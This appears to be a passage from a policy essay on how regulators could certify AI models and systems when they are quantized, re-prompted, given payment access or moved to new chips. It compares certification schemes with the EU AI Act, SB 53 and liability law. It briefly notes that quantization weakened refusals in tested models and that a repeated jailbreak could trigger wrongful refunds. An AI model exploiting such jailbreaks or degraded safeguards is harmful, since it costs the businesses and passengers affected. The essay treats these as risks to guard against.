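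The table applies the logic of each approach to these changes, showing who would have to notify whom and what would be retested.

| Change | Certificate for the model | Certificate for the system | Licence for the developer | Model with permitted configurations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit version | Developer tells regulator. A sample of the model's tests | Host tells airline, which tells regulator. The whole assistant | No notice, because the host has no licence | Host applies to regulator and tells airline. Critical behaviours, unless the file is already on the list |
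| New system prompt | No notice and no test | Airline tells regulator. The whole assistant | No notice | Airline keeps a record. A short fixed set of tests |
| Payment access | Airline asks developer, which asks regulator if the card excludes payments. Tasks with payments | Airline tells regulator. The whole assistant | No notice | Airline applies to regulator. Tasks with payments |
| Other chips | Regulator checks the security of any new site. No test of behaviour | Host tells airline, which tells regulator. The whole assistant | No notice | Host applies to regulator and tells airline. Reference answers and critical behaviours, unless the combination is on the list |

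The licence looks worst here partly because the developer makes none of these changes. If the developer also hosted the model and built the assistant, it would probably have to disclose the payment access, and perhaps the 4-bit version if its own tests showed a serious drop in refusals. Ball and Ramakrishnan are concerned with catastrophic risks at a handful of companies rather than errors like a wrongly refunded ticket.

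The 4-bit version has a new hash, so the original model certificate doesn't cover it. The developer must report changes, but if the weights are public, it may never have heard of the hosting company. The hosting company could instead apply for the equivalent of a supplemental type certificate. Once it has shown that a 4-bit file is acceptable, any other company can use the same file on an approved serving stack without repeating the tests.

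The system certificate is probably too demanding for the new prompt. An airline might edit its prompt several times a week, after a storm or a change in fares, and few regulators could read a notice for every edit. If the airline tests each version and keeps the complete text, an investigator can later see what instructions the assistant had. That record matters more than the notice, because nobody can tell from reading a prompt exactly how a model will respond to it.

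Payment access deserves the closest attention because the same mistake now costs money, but it is also the easiest change to limit. The scaffolding can refuse any refund above $200, whatever the model requests. Suppose tests show that at most 3 refunds in a million are wrong, and the assistant handles 100,000 refund requests a day. It would make at most about one wrong refund every three days, each costing no more than $200. Someone who found a jailbreak could repeat it many times, so the certificate would also need a daily cap on total refunds, which the scaffolding could enforce in the same way.

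Outsiders are least likely to notice a move to other chips. Different chips may round numbers differently, so the hosting company can't expect the model's answers to match the old reference answers exactly. It would have to show once that refusals and other critical behaviours stay within their margins on the new chips. It could then record new reference answers and check every later machine against those.

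The certificate with permitted configurations fits these cases best of the four approaches. It is the only one that requires some test of every change without ever requiring a test of everything. An inspector could also use it to know what to look for behind an endpoint. It would not replace rules for the developer, just as a type certificate does not replace a production certificate. A list of configurations would not show whether a company chose the right checkpoint, protected its weights from theft or hid a bad test result.

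### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. Developers of *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks, must document them, and developers of the most capable ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Other rules cover *high-risk AI systems*, such as those employers use to choose staff.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a developer's changes to a model differently from an outsider's. The Commission considers that a model's lifecycle begins with its large pretraining run, and that anything the developer does to it afterwards, including quantization, leaves it legally the same model. A developer that releases a 4-bit version therefore has no new model to register, but it must keep the documentation up to date. If the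 model is among the most capable, the developer must also keep assessing its risks for as long as it is in use.

An outsider that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or serious risks. As a rough test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into the original model. If the outsider can't find out or estimate how much that was, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations for the most capable models and a third of 10^23 for the rest. Even above the limit, the outsider has to document only its own changes. The Commission says in its *General FAQ* that it expects most fine-tuning to fall below the limit.

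The Commission uses a fraction because the same modification takes more computation on a larger model. That treats large and small models equally, but computation is a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed. Suppose a developer trained a model with a trillion weights using 3 × 10^25 operations, so that the limit for outsiders is 10^25. A hosting company's quantization software then runs 260,000 tokens of sample text through it. At about two operations per weight for each token, that takes

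2 × 10^12 × 260,000 ≈ 5 × 10^17 operations

This is about one 20-millionth of the limit, and new prompts and scaffolding use no training computation. Yet quantization sharply weakened refusals in some of the small models that Kadadekar tested. The guidelines aren't binding and the threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that a particular quantized model had changed significantly. But a hosting company that relied on the threshold alone would have no reason to check for such a change.

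The Act's test for high-risk systems is much closer to the idea of permitted configurations. SpringLex's *Article 96 Guidelines from the Commission on the implementation of this Regulation* defines a *substantial modification* as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment.

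Suppose a company sells a system that ranks job applicants. If the system's original assessment covered both the 16-bit and 4-bit versions of the model, the company can switch between them freely. If it covered only the 16-bit version, and the 4-bit one ranks applicants less accurately, the switch is probably a substantial modification. The company can therefore avoid trouble later by testing more configurations at the start.

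The duty can also pass to a distributor, an operator or another outsider. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, any of them can become responsible as the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or giving an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. An employer that used the airline's assistant to rank job applicants would become the provider by giving it a high-risk purpose. The airline's own assistant is probably not high-risk, even with access to payments, so none of its four changes would need a new assessment.

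Most of this has yet to take effect. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) reports that the Digital Omnibus law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, for uses such as employment and education, and to August 2, 2028, for safety components in regulated products. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. The guidelines on substantial modification were still in development in June 2026, according to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels research centre CERRE.

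Because of the delay, the modification test also determines which existing systems the duties cover. A high-risk system already in service when the duties begin will come under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. This spares companies from reassessing every old system at once, but it also gives them a reason not to update an old system, even when the update would make it safer. The Act applies directly to AI in aircraft only to a limited extent, and the EU relies on aviation law to add the AI requirements.

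### American laws and outside audits

The requirements of California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, attach to both the model and the developer. The law applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. They must publish a report by the day they deploy a new model or a substantially modified version of an old one. The report must state the model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, a little like a list of operating limitations. But no regulator approves the report, and it doesn't bind anyone who runs the model elsewhere.

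The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework explaining how they decide whether a modification is large enough to need a new report. This avoids a crude threshold and lets outsiders compare a company's rule with what the company does, but it also lets each company set whatever rule it likes. The hosting company and the airline in the example have no duty to report, because neither trained the model.

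The Center for Data Innovation worries that legal definitions of a frontier model will diverge. It notes that the European Commission can change its thresholds as technology improves, while SB 53 requires only a yearly reassessment. It wants Congress to have a federal centre develop a definition based on dangerous capabilities. Such a definition would help decide which models need scrutiny, but it would not settle which changes to a model require a new test.

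Outside audits bring American practice closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach. Illinois passed SB 315 in July 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, starting in 2028. The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary but quicker. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

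An auditor inside an AI developer could make many of the same kinds of checks that an aviation regulator makes in a factory. The auditor could examine how the company chooses a checkpoint, who can alter it before release and whether every server runs the intended software. Whether audits will go that far depends on standards that are still new or unwritten. An audit of the developer also would not cover a 4-bit copy of the model on another company's machines.

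### Product liability

Courts also distinguish unit defects from design defects. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a product has a *manufacturing defect* if it departs from its intended design, and the seller is liable even if it took all possible care. To prove a *design defect*, the injured person generally has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. If courts treat an AI service as a product, then because weights copy perfectly, most claims about them will have to allege a design defect, which is harder to prove. A list of approved configurations could make some claims easier, because a passenger harmed by a misrouted request or an unlisted quantized file could point to the difference between the service and its intended design. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products placed on the market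 after December 9, 2026, expressly counts software, including AI, as a product. Under its single test for both kinds of defect, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect. A manufacturer also remains liable for defects that arise from updates under its control. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes liable as a manufacturer. A hosting company that quantizes a model could therefore be responsible for the resulting harm, even if it used far too little computation to count as the model's provider under the AI Act.
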